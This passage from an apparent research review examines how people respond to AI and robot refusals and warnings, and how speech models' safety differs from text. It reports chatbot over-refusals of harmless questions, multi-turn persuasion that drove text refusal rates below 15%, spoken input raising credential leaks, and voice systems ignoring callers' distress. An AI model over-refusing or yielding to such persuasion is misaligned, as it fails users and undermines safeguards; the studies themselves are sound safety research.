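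Some complaints were about clear over-refusals. When a man mentioned that alcohol made him more tired than it used to, the chatbot said it couldn't give medical advice. He then worried about what the company might do with what he had said. When another person was exploring ritual uses of a prayer, the chatbot replied that it couldn't break curses. Both refusals harmed the conversation without preventing any danger.

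The interviews are a reason for caution about the high ratings for partial compliance. One frequent user distinguished "hard" refusals, which openly decline, from "soft" ones, which steer the conversation elsewhere. Hard refusals made her feel ashamed, but she had come to prefer them because she knew when they were happening. She thought soft refusals might feel gentler to newcomers but called them "camouflage" for people who keep using the system. Zheng and colleagues' participants read each type of refusal only once, so they had little chance to learn what a vague answer looks like. One person's account can't show that opinions change with experience, but a longer experiment could test whether they do.

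The same user liked a message from the companion app Replika that said it was still learning how to talk about the topic. This resembles the pattern in Pasch's data, where refusals that cited the machine's limits did better than refusals on ethical grounds. But if a company has forbidden a topic, telling users that the AI is still learning gives them a false reason. That could make them more likely to accept the refusal, and might also encourage them to try again later.

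Several participants wanted the chatbot to ask what they meant before it refused. One of the professionals said that if someone asked where to buy methamphetamine, she would want to know why, because a tenant might want the drug to give to a landlord in place of rent. Participants in *Beyond Compliance* (2026), a study of how AI might refuse creative writers, similarly said that asking why they wanted the AI's help could make a refusal "gentler" and prompt them to reflect. The researchers built one version that refused immediately and another that asked about the writer's motives first.

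Asking a question before refusing could be more polite and also improve judgement, since the answer may show that the request is harmless. But people can lie about their motives, and Jackson and Williams found that a clarifying question can imply that the machine is willing to help. "What are you hoping to do?" is less likely to imply this than "Which chemicals do you have?"

Repeating the same refusal may be the worst option. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) describes an "interactional dead end", in which the user escalates or leaves while the chatbot keeps giving the same reply. It recommends following a refusal with something else, such as acknowledging the person's view or suggesting a next step. Nahar and colleagues' result for repeated explanations is consistent with this advice, but neither work shows that varying refusals would stop people from pressing.

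### Refusing a harmful request aloud

Some of Tang and colleagues' participants noticed a change of speaker even in text. One said that hard refusals sounded "corporate" and clearly different from the main system. A voice assistant could make such a change deliberately by saying that the refusal comes from the company or by showing it on a screen instead of speaking it.

Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *How and Who Should Refuse Harmful Requests in Voice Interaction?*, assigned 144 people to one of four versions of a refusal by a voice AI. The refusal came from either the AI or the company and appeared as either speech or text.

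Participants felt more negative emotion and more reactance when the refusal came from the company instead of the AI, and when it came in text instead of speech. In both cases they also reported less trust and a weaker sense of social presence. The paper's abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size.

Because the text refusal interrupted a spoken exchange, its result doesn't clearly contradict the prediction that more social cues provoke more reactance. Two things changed at once: people read the refusal instead of hearing it, and the assistant stopped speaking to them. Doha Kim and colleagues conclude that the shift from speech to text itself has a large effect on the experience. Their experiment can't show whether people would react better to a spoken refusal than to a written one in an ordinary text chat.

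To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to vary the channel of the conversation as well as that of the refusal.

| Conversation | Spoken refusal | Written refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken | Tested by Kim and colleagues | Tested by Kim and colleagues |
| Written | Would show the effect of switching to speech | Would show the effect of text without a switch |

People in the written conversation should react worse to the spoken refusal if the switch is the cause, and better if speech makes refusals easier to accept.

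The qualitative findings from participants' comments complicate the ratings. Changing the messenger discouraged attempts to persuade the system and reduced harmful intent more effectively, but left people feeling more disrupted and uncomfortable. Trust and emotion alone would favour keeping the AI as the speaker, but a designer who wanted people to stop pressing might choose the company. People may have stopped arguing because it seemed pointless, since a company's policy is harder to change through argument than the response of an assistant that is listening. One participant in the tower experiments gave a similar reason for sparing the tower.

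These findings come from participants' comments rather than a count of repeated requests, and the abstract doesn't report whether anyone looked for the harmful information elsewhere. Every request was inappropriate by design, so the experiment could not show whether people would accept a needless refusal from the company as readily.

Moving the whole refusal to a screen seems to be disruptive, at least when people don't expect it. The experiment did not test the compromise of having the machine say "I can't help with that" aloud and then show its reasons on the screen. This would keep the conversation going in the same voice and let people reread the explanation, and it might avoid much of the disruption.

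### Four weeks of text or voice

A longer trial can show whether the effects of a voice outlast its novelty. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) followed 981 people who were asked to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Each person was randomly assigned to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked.

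The trial measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning compulsive use with harmful effects. It did not test refusals or warnings, but it is still useful for judging how a voice might matter over time, because people's dependence on an assistant could influence how they respond to its refusals.

| Form | Average daily use | Difference from text |
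|---|---|---|
| Text | 4.35 minutes | none |
| Neutral voice | 5.56 minutes | 28% longer |
| Engaging voice | 6.16 minutes | 42% longer |

People spent longer with either voice than with text. The extra minutes don't necessarily mean that they found voice more engaging, because a spoken answer takes a fixed time to play, while a reader can skim a written one. Nearly 70% of participants had never used ChatGPT's voice mode before, but average use across the whole trial changed little over the four weeks, so there was no sign that interest generally faded as the novelty wore off.

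After adjusting for time spent, Fang and colleagues found that both voice groups were slightly less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than the text group. These advantages shrank or disappeared among heavier users. With longer daily use, the neutral voice group also socialised less and had more problematic use than the text group.

Adjusting for time spent may make voice look better than it is. The voices increased the time people spent with the chatbot, and longer use was associated with more loneliness and dependence. Comparing people who spent the same amount of time therefore leaves out any harm the voices caused by keeping people talking. But lonely people may simply have talked for longer, in which case the extra time did not cause their loneliness.

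The trial can't isolate the effect of the voice's sound either. The text group used default ChatGPT, while the researchers instructed the neutral voice to be more professional and the engaging voice to be more emotionally responsive. These instructions changed what the chatbot said as well as how it spoke. Keeping the answers identical over four weeks would be hard, because people reply differently in speech and the conversations would soon diverge.

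An exploratory analysis found that people who trusted the chatbot more tended to become more emotionally dependent on it. A refusal might persuade such a person more, because they trust the chatbot, or hurt them more, as it hurt the people who told Tang and colleagues that they felt betrayed. The researchers could have distinguished these possibilities by adding a few scripted refusals and warnings in the first and last weeks and recording what people did after each one.

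Doha Kim and colleagues' experiment was the only one of these two comparisons between speech and text to test a refusal. Neither comparison tested a warning about a hazard or added a face or a body to the voice. An experiment could give the same refusal in the same synthetic voice through a speaker, an animated face and a robot, and include some refusals of harmless requests. Researchers could then count how often people asked again in each case, and how often they were right to do so.

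## Field studies and interviews outside the laboratory

Everyone who rated or received those refusals had agreed to take part in a study, so most of them at least paid attention to the machine. A shopper approached by a robot can walk on. Apart from the mall test of a spoken warning about a slippery floor, the evidence on people who have not agreed to take part comes mainly from robots that enforce small rules in public and from automated telephone calls.

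### Asking pedestrians to put their phones away

*Stop Doing it! Approaching Strategy for a Robot to Admonish Pedestrians* (2019) first reported an experiment in which a robot told people off in a Japanese shopping mall that bans phone use while walking. Mizumaru (2023) gives a full account in *Study on Design of Robot-Induced Social Interactions*.

The researchers first watched an experienced security guard approach 12 hired pedestrians, who pretended to be smoking or lost. Without realising it, he walked faster towards the smokers (1.31 metres per second, against 1.13). In 17 of 24 such approaches he also changed direction at the last moment and cut in front of them. If they kept walking, he stayed just ahead of them and kept talking.

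The researchers then programmed a humanoid robot on wheels to approach people either as the guard approached a smoker or in the friendlier way he approached lost visitors. On ten weekday afternoons, a hidden operator picked out people using a phone while walking. The robot told each of them, in the same words, that this was dangerous and asked them to stop. Eight of the 13 people it approached like a guard put their phones away (62%), compared with two of the 11 it approached in the friendly way (18%). The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.047), but its 95% interval runs from about 8 to 78 percentage points.

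Because the words were the same, the result is fairly direct evidence that the way a body moves can change whether people comply. But a robot that cuts in front of someone is also harder to miss and to walk past. One pedestrian swerved to avoid the robot and stopped using the phone only when the robot blocked the way again. In that case the robot was partly a physical obstruction, like the smoke in the school-shooting simulation.

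Novelty probably helped too. All seven people interviewed after the guard-like approach said the robot had impressed or surprised them, but only three said it had convinced them of the danger. One person who ignored the robot had put the phone away by the time a human researcher walked up. A guard at the mall estimated that 80% of people obey him. His estimate is only a recollection, but it agrees with the laboratory finding that people obey humans more than robots.

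In *Stop Ignoring Me!* (Schneider, Liu and colleagues, 2022), a robot made the same request of 160 pedestrians in a mall over four days, and about half ignored it. Interviews with 19 of the pedestrians suggested that those who ignored the robot justified this by trivialising what had happened. Drawing on cognitive dissonance theory, the researchers argue that people who know they are breaking a rule feel uncomfortable, and can relieve the discomfort either by stopping or by deciding that the matter is unimportant. The second option is easy with a robot, because people can tell themselves that a machine's reprimand doesn't count.

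The researchers then changed the robot's strategy to counter this excuse before people could use it. In another four days of testing with 167 pedestrians, significantly fewer people ignored the robot. The researchers tested the two versions one after the other, so a different mix of shoppers could explain some of the improvement. Still, the result suggests that designers can keep more people from ignoring a robot in ways other than making it faster or more imposing.

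Neither study compared the robot with a written request. Signs and announcements in Japan already ask people not to use phones while walking, and the people the robot addressed had not responded to those. But the robot also singled people out, which a sign does not do, so a staff member who silently held up a card in front of the same pedestrian might have done just as well.

### Robot guards at a door and in a queue

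*Robot authority and human obedience* (2017) describes an experiment in which a robot acted as a security guard in a public building. On two Sunday afternoons, a team at the University of Technology Sydney stationed a large two-armed robot in front of an exit. It told anyone who approached that the exit was closed and that they should use another 30 metres away. At first it also held a sign saying that the exit was closed, and 29 of 37 people obeyed (78%). Later each day it had no sign, but it rose and spread its arms at people who kept coming, and 29 of 48 people obeyed (60%).

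People found the arm movements more aggressive, but the movements did not make them more obedient. The 18-point drop could be due to chance (interval roughly −1 to 37) or to the loss of the sign. Those who disobeyed rated the robot as less safe and less human-like than those who obeyed did, but they gave these ratings afterwards.

People could still use the exit by walking around the robot and pressing a button. Those who obeyed had therefore accepted a false message, and in the terms used earlier, the experiment measured *b* without *a*. Accepting the message meant only a short walk, so they had little reason to check it.

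A robot in a guard's uniform had much more success at a children's amusement event. *Field Trial of a Queue-Managing Security Guard Robot* (Edirisinghe, Satake and colleagues, 2024) describes how it managed the queue for a train ride over ten days. The robot directed 2,421 of 2,486 visitors to their places. It also reprimanded people who stood in the wrong place or failed to move up, and they corrected themselves in 52 of 54 cases (96%), sometimes after a second or third reminder. Staff had to step in for the other two.

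These visitors wanted to ride the train and had to stand in line to get on it. They gave up almost nothing by obeying, whereas the pedestrians in the mall had to stop something they were enjoying. Many parents also wanted to set an example for their children. The robot's uniform may have contributed, but the researchers did not test the robot without it.

The interviews give some idea of why people complied. Of the six reprimanded visitors who agreed to talk, four said they had realised they were in the wrong, which is closer to accepting a warning than to pitying a sobbing robot. Among 73 visitors whom the robot had not reprimanded, 66 said they would obey if it did. Thirty of them thought it would be much like a reprimand from a person, and 11 mentioned advantages of a robot, such as being less offensive. A machine's low social standing may therefore make its criticism easier to accept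 as well as to ignore.

Edirisinghe and colleagues excluded eight other incidents from their count because the incidents did not involve real disobedience. In one, the robot had already reprimanded some visitors when its operator realised that they had done nothing wrong. Excluding such cases makes sense for measuring obedience, but they would show how people respond to a mistaken reprimand.

In *Piggybacking Robots* (Booth, Tompkin and colleagues, 2017), a robot asked people to let it into a dormitory, a request they had good reason to reject. Only three of 16 individuals (19%) let it in without a disguise, compared with about 80% when it was disguised as a food-delivery robot. An apparent purpose seems to have made far more difference than the robot's body, which people saw in both cases. Groups admitted the undisguised robot more often than individuals did (10 of 14), and that difference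 is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.009). People may feel safer or more playful in company.

| Request | Setting | Complied |
|---|---|---|
| Stop using a phone, friendly approach | Shopping mall | 2 of 11 (18%) |
| Stop using a phone, guard-like approach | Shopping mall | 8 of 13 (62%) |
| Stop using a phone, before the change of strategy | Shopping mall | About half of 160 |
| Use another exit, speech and a sign | Public building | 29 of 37 (78%) |
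| Use another exit, speech and arm movements | Public building | 29 of 48 (60%) |
| Line up properly | Children's event | 52 of 54 (96%) |
| Let the robot in, individuals | Dormitory | 3 of 16 (19%) |
| Let the robot in, groups | Dormitory | 10 of 14 (71%) |

Rates of obedience to a robot in public range from 18% to 96%, so no level is typical. The request itself, and whether the robot seemed entitled to make it, probably matter at least as much as the robot's design.

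A robot's physical presence may have no effect if the robot does nothing. ZME Science (2016) reported that people took as much food when a robot was left to guard it as when the robot was absent. Matthias Scheutz, who worked on the tower experiments, attributed the result to the robot's failure to speak to people or watch them, and thought that people did not expect such a robot to object or report them.

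*Peek into the 'White-Box'* (2025) describes a street robot that signalled when it was uncertain, so that passers-by could help. In 15.5 hours at three locations, people stepped in 29 times. The reported foot traffic implies that about 13,200 people went past, or 455 for every intervention. Many of them would not have been nearby when the robot was stuck, so this figure greatly understates how willing people were to help. But it suggests that a signal addressed to nobody in particular is easy to ignore, even when it comes from a robot in the same street.

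### Testing voices on the telephone

Companies can test a voice on far more people than they could reach with a robot. In *The AI Voice Assortment Problem*, Jia, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran five randomized field experiments with 123,946 outbound calls from chatbots to customers, or about 25,000 calls per experiment. If those 25,000 calls were split evenly between two voices and one call in ten succeeded, the margin of error on the difference in success rates would be about 0.7 percentage points, compared with about 30 points in many robot studies.

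The study measured persuasion, so a voice did well if it got the customer to agree, whether or not the customer gained from agreeing. Gentle and stern tones were both more persuasive than a flirtatious one. The apparent age of the voice made no overall difference, and its gender mattered only in combination with its tone. These effects also varied with the customer's gender, the price of the product, the type of city and whether the call came on a weekday or at the weekend, so no voice was best in every case.

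Jia and colleagues explain this with adaptive structuration theory, which holds that a technology's features have no fixed effect because people respond to them according to their situation. A stern voice might work for one customer or purchase but not another. If so, a company can't test voices once and use the winner for everything. It would be especially risky to choose a voice for safety warnings based on how well it sold products.

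In one of the clearest results, chatbots that made their point as a statement persuaded more people than those that used ordinary or rhetorical questions. The difference was in wording, not sound, so a company could also test it in text.

*The Sound of Persuasion* describes an experiment that separated voice from rhetorical strategy more carefully. In it, 4,300 people talked by telephone with AI agents that tried to change their minds on a political topic. All the agents had the same prompt, but the researchers randomly gave them a male- or female-sounding voice. Overall, the two voices were equally persuasive. However, arguing for positions that conflicted with gender stereotypes made female-sounding voices less persuasive, but not male-sounding ones.

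An average effect of zero can therefore hide effects that matter for particular messages. Nobody in this experiment received a warning, but if the penalty carried over to warnings, people might take the same advice about a power tool less seriously from a female-sounding assistant. As with accents, this difference could only make calibration worse.

People's responses also depend on whether they think a human or a machine is speaking. Xu, Dai and Yan (2026), in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, randomly assigned 11,000 truck drivers on a Chinese freight platform to different versions of a call from a chatbot dispatcher. Response rates were about 11% lower when the chatbot disclosed that it was one. Making it sound more human, for example with interjections, raised response rates. A company that cared only about response rates would have a reason to hide that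 the caller is a chatbot, although the offer of work is the same either way.

The most demanding request was for money, in calls to people who had fallen behind on consumer loans. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied these calls in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, using a randomized experiment and a regression discontinuity, which compares people just on either side of a cut-off. AI callers were substantially less effective than human ones. Having humans take over six days after the missed payment closed much, but not all, of the gap. A year later, borrowers first called by the AI had repaid 1% less of the original late payment than those called only by humans, and they were more likely to miss later payments.

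Choi and colleagues suggest that a promise to an AI feels less binding. This fits the pooled finding that people behave less morally towards machines but are about as willing to rely on them. Their explanation also suggests that how much less persuasive an AI voice is depends on what the message appeals to. A debt call relies on people feeling obliged to keep a promise, while a warning about fumes gives them a reason to protect themselves, which should matter as much whoever delivers it. A refusal may be more like the debt call if it relies on the user feeling bad about insisting. But human collectors also choose their own words and can improvise, so the gap between them and the AI can't be attributed to the sound of its voice.

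### What companion users expect from a visible guide

Mixed-reality glasses could give an assistant a visible body in the user's own surroundings without a robot. In *If I Can See You*, Chen, Zhan and Jin (2026) asked 17 people who already had close relationships with AI companions to imagine this. Twelve thought of their companion as a close friend and five as a romantic partner. The participants kept photo diaries for three weeks, and the researchers used AI to add companions to scenes based on the photos before interviewing them.

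Several participants expected to trust a companion more if they could see it beside them. One said that if it pointed the wrong way, "I might follow without questioning it", and imagined it leading people towards traffic or, in an emergency, away from an exit. Chen and colleagues conclude that guidance from a visible companion may feel like directions to act on instead of information to evaluate. Another participant thought a wrong direction would be more dangerous in a park, where it could mean falling down stairs, than at home, where it might mean tripping over a dumbbell. A third worried most about unfamiliar places, where users can't easily judge the advice.

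These are predictions about a device the participants had not used. The first closely resembles what happened in the staged fire, where people followed a robot away from the exit they knew. But people who can describe a risk this clearly in an interview might be more careful when they meet it, or might forget it entirely. The participants were also unusually attached to their companions, so other people might find it easier to ignore an animated figure in their kitchen.

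Some participants expected a voice to keep them more alert. One said a voice AI constantly reminds people that they aren't talking to a human, while an embodied AI might make them feel they no longer need human help. This is the opposite of the usual worry about voices, but it makes sense if people compare a voice with a body rather than with text.

A kind of refusal that the experiments have not covered also came up in the interviews, one where the user wants the AI to refuse and someone else has to accept it. If other people can see a companion, they can ask it about its owner. One participant wanted it to answer simple questions, such as whether he was at home, but not more complicated ones, because it knew so much about him. A friend who hears "I can't tell you that" from a figure standing in the room may press harder or conclude that there is something to hide.

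### Why selling is a weak stand-in for warning

In the field experiments, unlike in most laboratory studies, people had something at stake. Borrowers paid or kept their own money, and pedestrians were on their way somewhere. But the telephone experiments compared one voice with another, or an AI with a person. None sent the same message in writing to a matched group, so even with 123,946 calls, they don't show whether a voice works better than a text.

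Refusals are even rarer in field studies. The robot at the exit came closest because it stood between people and something they wanted, but nobody had asked it for anything. A caller selling a product has the opposite problem from a system that refuses, since the caller seeks agreement from someone who may not care, while the system has to turn down a request that matters to the person making it.

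A more basic difference between selling and warning is that researchers usually cannot score a customer's decision as right or wrong. One customer may benefit from buying and another from hanging up, so a higher sales rate does not measure how well customers judged. Customers may also resist because they know the caller profits if they agree. A smoke warning gives them less cause for suspicion, so the voice that sells best could be unnecessary for warnings, or even harmful if it reminded people of advertising.

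Fraud alerts would be a better test. When a payment looks suspicious, a bank could warn the customer either by text message or in a synthetic voice, chosen at random, using the same words. Customers would then decide whether to cancel with their own money at stake, and the bank would later learn which payments were fraudulent. The share of fraudulent payments that customers cancelled would give *a*, and the share of genuine ones they cancelled would give *b*. In a second version, the bank's assistant could refuse to release the payment until someone had checked it. The bank could then count how many customers called back to argue, and how many of those were right.

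## What text-only tests of models can show

A bank could run such a trial only once it had a working voice assistant, but developers need to know earlier whether a model refuses and warns when it should. Most tests of this use written prompts and answers, and their results may not carry over to a product that speaks or has a body. The model may answer a spoken request differently from the same request in writing, and people may be more or less likely to do what a message asks when they hear it than when they read it.

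In the earlier formula for proper responses, the first gap changes *q*, the share of messages that are right, and the second changes *a* and *b*, the shares of right and wrong messages that people accept. The effects of the two gaps can cancel out, leaving the rate of proper responses unchanged. In the invented example, readers responded properly 69% of the time when 90% of messages were right. If only 60% of spoken messages are right, listeners to the persuasive voice also respond properly 69% of the time, but they accept a wrong message in 22% of all cases, compared with 4% for readers.

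### When the same request is spoken

*VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the first gap in eight speech models or variants, in English and Chinese. Its 22 tasks fall into two tiers. In the first, the risk is in the words themselves, as in a request for help with a crime. Each item in this tier exists as text, as clean speech, and as speech with varied speakers and background sounds. In the second, the words are harmless, and only the voice or the background gives a reason to answer differently, as when a child asks how to use a power drill.

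In the first tier, switching from text to speech did little to reduce refusals of openly harmful requests. When nobody tried to get around the refusals, the open models and GPT-4o-Audio refused more than 91% of these requests. Gemini-3-Pro refused 82.5% of the English requests in text and 92.1% in clean speech, so a text-only test would have underestimated its refusal rate in speech. Persistent attempts over several turns to talk the models out of refusing brought most refusal rates in text below 15%. Refusal rates in speech fell somewhat less, perhaps because the models gave shorter answers to spoken requests.

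Other safeguards did not carry over to speech as well. Gemini-3-Pro revealed credentials such as account numbers and passwords in 23.9% of written tests, 77.7% of tests in clean speech and 81.2% of tests in varied speech. Some of these leaks may be harmless, because the scoring counts any repeated credential as a leak, even when the user has just dictated it and wants it read back. But the same rule applied to the written tests, so it can't explain why the rate more than tripled in speech.

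*Safety for Whom?* (2026) tested assistants on harmful spoken requests and found that how often a model gave an unsafe answer depended on the type of harm, such as physical, financial or sexual. A developer who checked only the overall rate could miss a serious weakness in one category.

How well a text test applies to a voice product also depends on how the product processes speech. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes systems that transcribe speech and pass the words to a text model from systems that process the audio more directly. In the first kind, the language model receives text, so a text test examines nearly the same input, apart from transcription errors. In the second kind, the sound can affect the answer. Aloufi and colleagues compared matched text and audio inputs in two open models of the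 second kind and found systematic differences in how often the models refused and how toxic their answers were.

### When only the voice carries the risk

The second tier of Wang and colleagues' test has no text version, because a transcript would leave out the cue that calls for caution. They counted a response as appropriate only if the model detected the cue and then warned the user or declined. In an example on the *VoxSafeBench* website, a child asks how to cut vegetables with a kitchen knife. Gemini-3-Pro told the child never to use one without a grown-up present, while GPT-4o-Audio gave the standard adult tutorial.

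To find out why models failed, Wang and colleagues also asked them directly about the cue, for example whether the speaker was a child or an adult. In another test, they wrote the cue into the transcript ("The speaker is a child"). The table shows Gemini-3-Pro's results and the best result from three text models given the written cue.

| Cue | Identified when asked | Appropriate response to audio | Appropriate response to written cue | Best text model with written cue |
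|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child speaking | 83.1% | 39.5% | 85.0% | 92.5% |
| Child in the background | 84.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% | 99.5% |
| Slurred speech | 92.5% | 76.1% | 92.0% | 100% |
| Angry speech | 64.3% | 16.3% | 32.0% | 88.8% |

Gemini-3-Pro could usually identify a child's voice, and it usually gave a suitable answer when the transcript mentioned a child. But when only the voice indicated a child, it gave a suitable answer less than half the time. A text-only test would have missed this failure. The model responded poorly to anger even with a written cue, so a text-only test could have found most of that problem.

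The gap was wider in other models. Qwen3-Omni identified a child's voice 90% of the time but responded appropriately to it only 0.5% of the time, and GPT-4o-Audio never did. All the models had received a reminder that the speaker and background might matter, so they could do worse without one. Most of the audio was synthetic, but replacing it with human recordings in four of the tests changed average scores by only about 3 percentage points.

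These scores measure caution better than judgement. A model that treated every speaker as a child would score perfectly on the child-voice items but would frustrate adults. The question about the speaker's age may have the same weakness. Kimi-Audio identified the speaker correctly only 1.3% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing between two options, which suggests that all the clips contained children and that it nearly always answered "adult". If so, a model that tended to answer "child" would have scored well without being any better at recognising age.

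Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026), in *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, avoided this problem by using the same words in two tones of voice. In June 2026, they tested four commercial systems that take in and produce speech: OpenAI's GPT Realtime 2, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 Omni. Each system played one of three roles:

- An emergency dispatcher called back a number that had been cut off. The caller said everything was fine, either calmly or while crying.
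- A bank officer checked an $8,400 transfer. The caller authorised it in a calm or frightened voice.
- A recruiter asked for volunteers. The caller agreed sincerely or sarcastically.

The researchers ran each combination of system, role and tone five times. All four systems ended the call with the crying person in every run, as they did with the calm one. They approved the frightened caller's transfer in 19 of 20 runs and signed up the sarcastic volunteer in all 20. Five runs are too few to measure one system's failure rate precisely, but a result this consistent across four systems and three roles is unlikely to be chance.

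Three of the four systems could reliably identify the crying, fear or sarcasm when asked about it directly. But when lines written for a small child were spoken in older adults' voices, GPT Realtime 2 typically estimated the speaker's age at about five. A system that recognises a child's voice when the words are neutral might therefore fail when the words suggest someone else.

Telling the systems not to rely on words alone helped in one role, where they referred the frightened caller's transfer to other staff in 15 of 20 runs and still approved the calm caller's in 16 of 20. A milder instruction to pay attention to the voice made GPT Realtime 2 refer both callers' transfers in three of five runs, so it became more cautious without getting better at telling the callers apart. In the emergency role, the stronger instruction made the systems mention the caller's distress more often, but they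 kept the line open in only one of 20 runs. Scoring those calls by whether the system showed concern would miss that it hung up in nearly all of them.

People would also get some of these calls wrong. Five listeners heard the intended emotion in all 15 judgements of the emotional clips, but they also heard it in four of the 15 judgements of the neutral clips. A system that heard emotion as readily as those listeners, and acted on it, would sometimes delay an ordinary transfer or send help to someone who didn't need it.

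A transcript of the failed calls would look unremarkable, with a caller saying that everything was fine and a dispatcher saying goodbye. Bartelds and colleagues point out that an evaluator who reads only the transcript will miss the failure. The formula for proper responses does not capture it either, because it covers only the messages that a system gives, and a system that stays silent when it should have warned someone gives no message to accept.

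### Why refusal training in text may not carry over

Refusal training changes how a model responds to the internal activity that a request produces. Typed words enter the language model directly, while speech usually passes through an audio encoder, which turns sound into numbers, and then through a component that converts those numbers into a form the language model can use. The same sentence can therefore produce different activity when spoken than when typed, so a model trained to refuse typed requests may or may not refuse the same requests when spoken.

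Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SARSteer*, looked for such a difference inside Qwen2-Audio, an open speech model. When requests were typed, harmful and harmless ones overlapped in the model's early layers and became separable only in the middle layers. When requests were spoken, the two kinds were separable from the start. A safety method that relies on the typed pattern, shifting the model's activity from harmful towards harmless, failed on speech and made the model less safe. The internal difference was inferred from a two-dimensional plot of high-dimensional data, which can distort distances, but the method's failure was observed directly.

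Lin and colleagues used patterns taken from written refusals to make the model refuse harmful spoken requests more often. The model could apply what it had learned about refusing in text to speech, but spoken requests did not always activate that learning.

Telling a speech model to refuse more can make it refuse harmless questions too. On pairs of similar harmful and harmless questions, Qwen2-Audio refused 62.0% of the harmful ones and 21.6% of the harmless ones. Adding one instruction raised these figures to 90.0% and 63.6%. The gap fell from 40 percentage points to 26, so the model became worse at telling the two apart. The problem hardly showed on an ordinary set of harmless audio questions, where refusals stayed below 3%. A test of over-refusal therefore needs harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, in speech as much as in text.

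Models' failure to act on a child's voice or a caller's crying probably has another cause. Wang and colleagues suggest that models are trained mainly to recover the words from speech. If the training examples rarely include the same question with different correct answers for a child and an adult, the model is unlikely to learn to answer them differently. Adding more refusals of harmful sentences to the training data would not fix this.

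### The same words, read and heard

Even if a model gives the same answer in text and speech, a benchmark that counts refusals can't show whether users accept them, because it ends with the model's answer. The robot experiment that compared spoken and written protests measured acceptance, but it was too small to show which worked better.

Tests designed for voice products can have the same limit. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes safety tests for the voice models the company released in July 2026. The tests used prompts from real conversations and synthetic spoken prompts, and testers also tried child-like voices. If the system detects unsafe content during a call, it can interrupt the model, play a spoken safety message, show sources of support in text or end the call. The published scores cover the models' responses, but not whether people follow the spoken message or whether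 someone whose call has ended calms down or immediately calls back.

The scores for real conversations also have limits as evidence about the first gap. OpenAI transcribed the audio before generating the models' responses. If the models received only the transcript, the test could not measure how they handled tone or background sounds. OpenAI also chose cases that its older voice models had handled badly, which gives the new models an advantage in the comparison.

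Human ratings bring a text-only test closer to users' experience, but readers and listeners can disagree about which response is better. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) had 94 people rate pairs of chatbot responses, presented either as text or in a synthetic voice. Readers and listeners preferred the same response for only 53 of 100 prompts, close to the 50 expected by chance.

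Some of this disagreement is noise, because many pairs were nearly tied and two groups of readers would have disagreed about some of them too. Agreement rose when the researchers counted only pairs with a clear favourite. Other differences seem to come from whether people read or heard the responses. Longer responses got higher ratings in both text and audio, but the advantage was about 40% larger in text. In their comments, readers more often mentioned detail, while listeners more often mentioned whether the response helped the user.

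Broukhim and colleagues left out conversations about safety and refusals, so the 53% does not show how readers and listeners would differ over a refusal. The result on length still suggests that a developer who tested refusals on readers might choose the one with the fullest explanation, which listeners might value less than readers do.

Even asking listeners to rate a model would not show whether they act on what it says. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants found language models more rational, trustworthy and convincing than human advisers. But the amount they then donated did not differ by whether a model, a person or nobody had advised them.

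### How readers' preferences enter training

Ratings also affect how models behave. Developers often use them to train a reward model, which predicts how much people would like a response, and then train the language model to produce responses that score well. If the reward model gives one kind of refusal a low score, the language model learns to use it less.

Participants in Zheng and colleagues' study preferred vague partial answers to open refusals. The researchers also had five reward models, and GPT-4o acting as a judge, rate the same kinds of response. They tested each request with no stated motive, with an innocent motive and with a harmful one. The reward models often scored partial answers lowest, and several scored direct refusals highest when the motive was harmful. The nine language models they tested also used partial answers less than other forms of refusal, which is the pattern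 such scores would encourage.

The reward models also differed from each other. On requests that looked harmful, two of them ranked full compliance highest whatever the motive, while others ranked it lower. The choice of reward model could therefore change how often a language model refuses and how it words the refusal. These reward models date from about 2024, and newer ones may score refusals differently.

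Zheng and colleagues conclude that reward models undervalue partial answers. That is right if the aim is to please users, but the low scores may be useful if they discourage a model from hiding that it has withheld something.

Broukhim and colleagues report that most preference training for speech uses text datasets that developers have converted to audio. A reward model trained on these datasets would learn the preferences of people who read the responses. It could also misestimate how strong a preference is. When listeners named a winner, their ratings of the two responses differed by an average of 28 points out of 100, compared with 42 for readers. A cut-off chosen for text could therefore treat many of the listeners' real preferences as ties.

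One developer has trained refusals specifically for speech. Thinking Machines' *Interaction Models* introduces a model that can listen and speak at the same time. The company wanted its spoken refusals to be phrased naturally "but no less firm", so it used a text-to-speech model to create training examples of refusals and over-refusals on a range of forbidden topics. It also used automated attacks to create training data for longer spoken conversations, while keeping the model's behaviour close to its refusals in text.

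The announcement reports a 99.0% refusal rate on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, but the test used text. It reports no test of whether users found the spoken refusals clear, stopped asking or tried another way. Making spoken refusals more conversational is sensible, since a refusal written to be read can sound stiff or go on too long. But it could also make them sound more negotiable, and only a test with users could show whether it does.

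### An experiment with four forms

To measure the second gap, researchers would give people the same messages in four forms: text on a screen, a voice from a loudspeaker, a talking face on a screen and a robot in the room. Some messages would be valid and others mistaken. The researchers would measure what people did in response.

A parcel-packing task would work for testing both warnings and refusals. Participants would pack wrapped jars into boxes and ask an assistant to print the labels. They would earn money for each acceptable parcel and lose some for each one that contained a cracked jar or exceeded the weight limit.

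For a warning, the assistant would say, "One of those jars is cracked. Put the blue one aside." The blue jar would be cracked in the version with a valid warning and intact in the version with a mistaken one. Participants could unwrap it to check, but this would take time. For a refusal, the assistant would say, "I won't print that label, because the parcel is over five kilograms." Participants could weigh the parcel on scales across the room, ask again, press an override button or use a second printer in the corridor. Researchers would log use of the second printer to see whether people who seem to accept the refusal print the label there instead.

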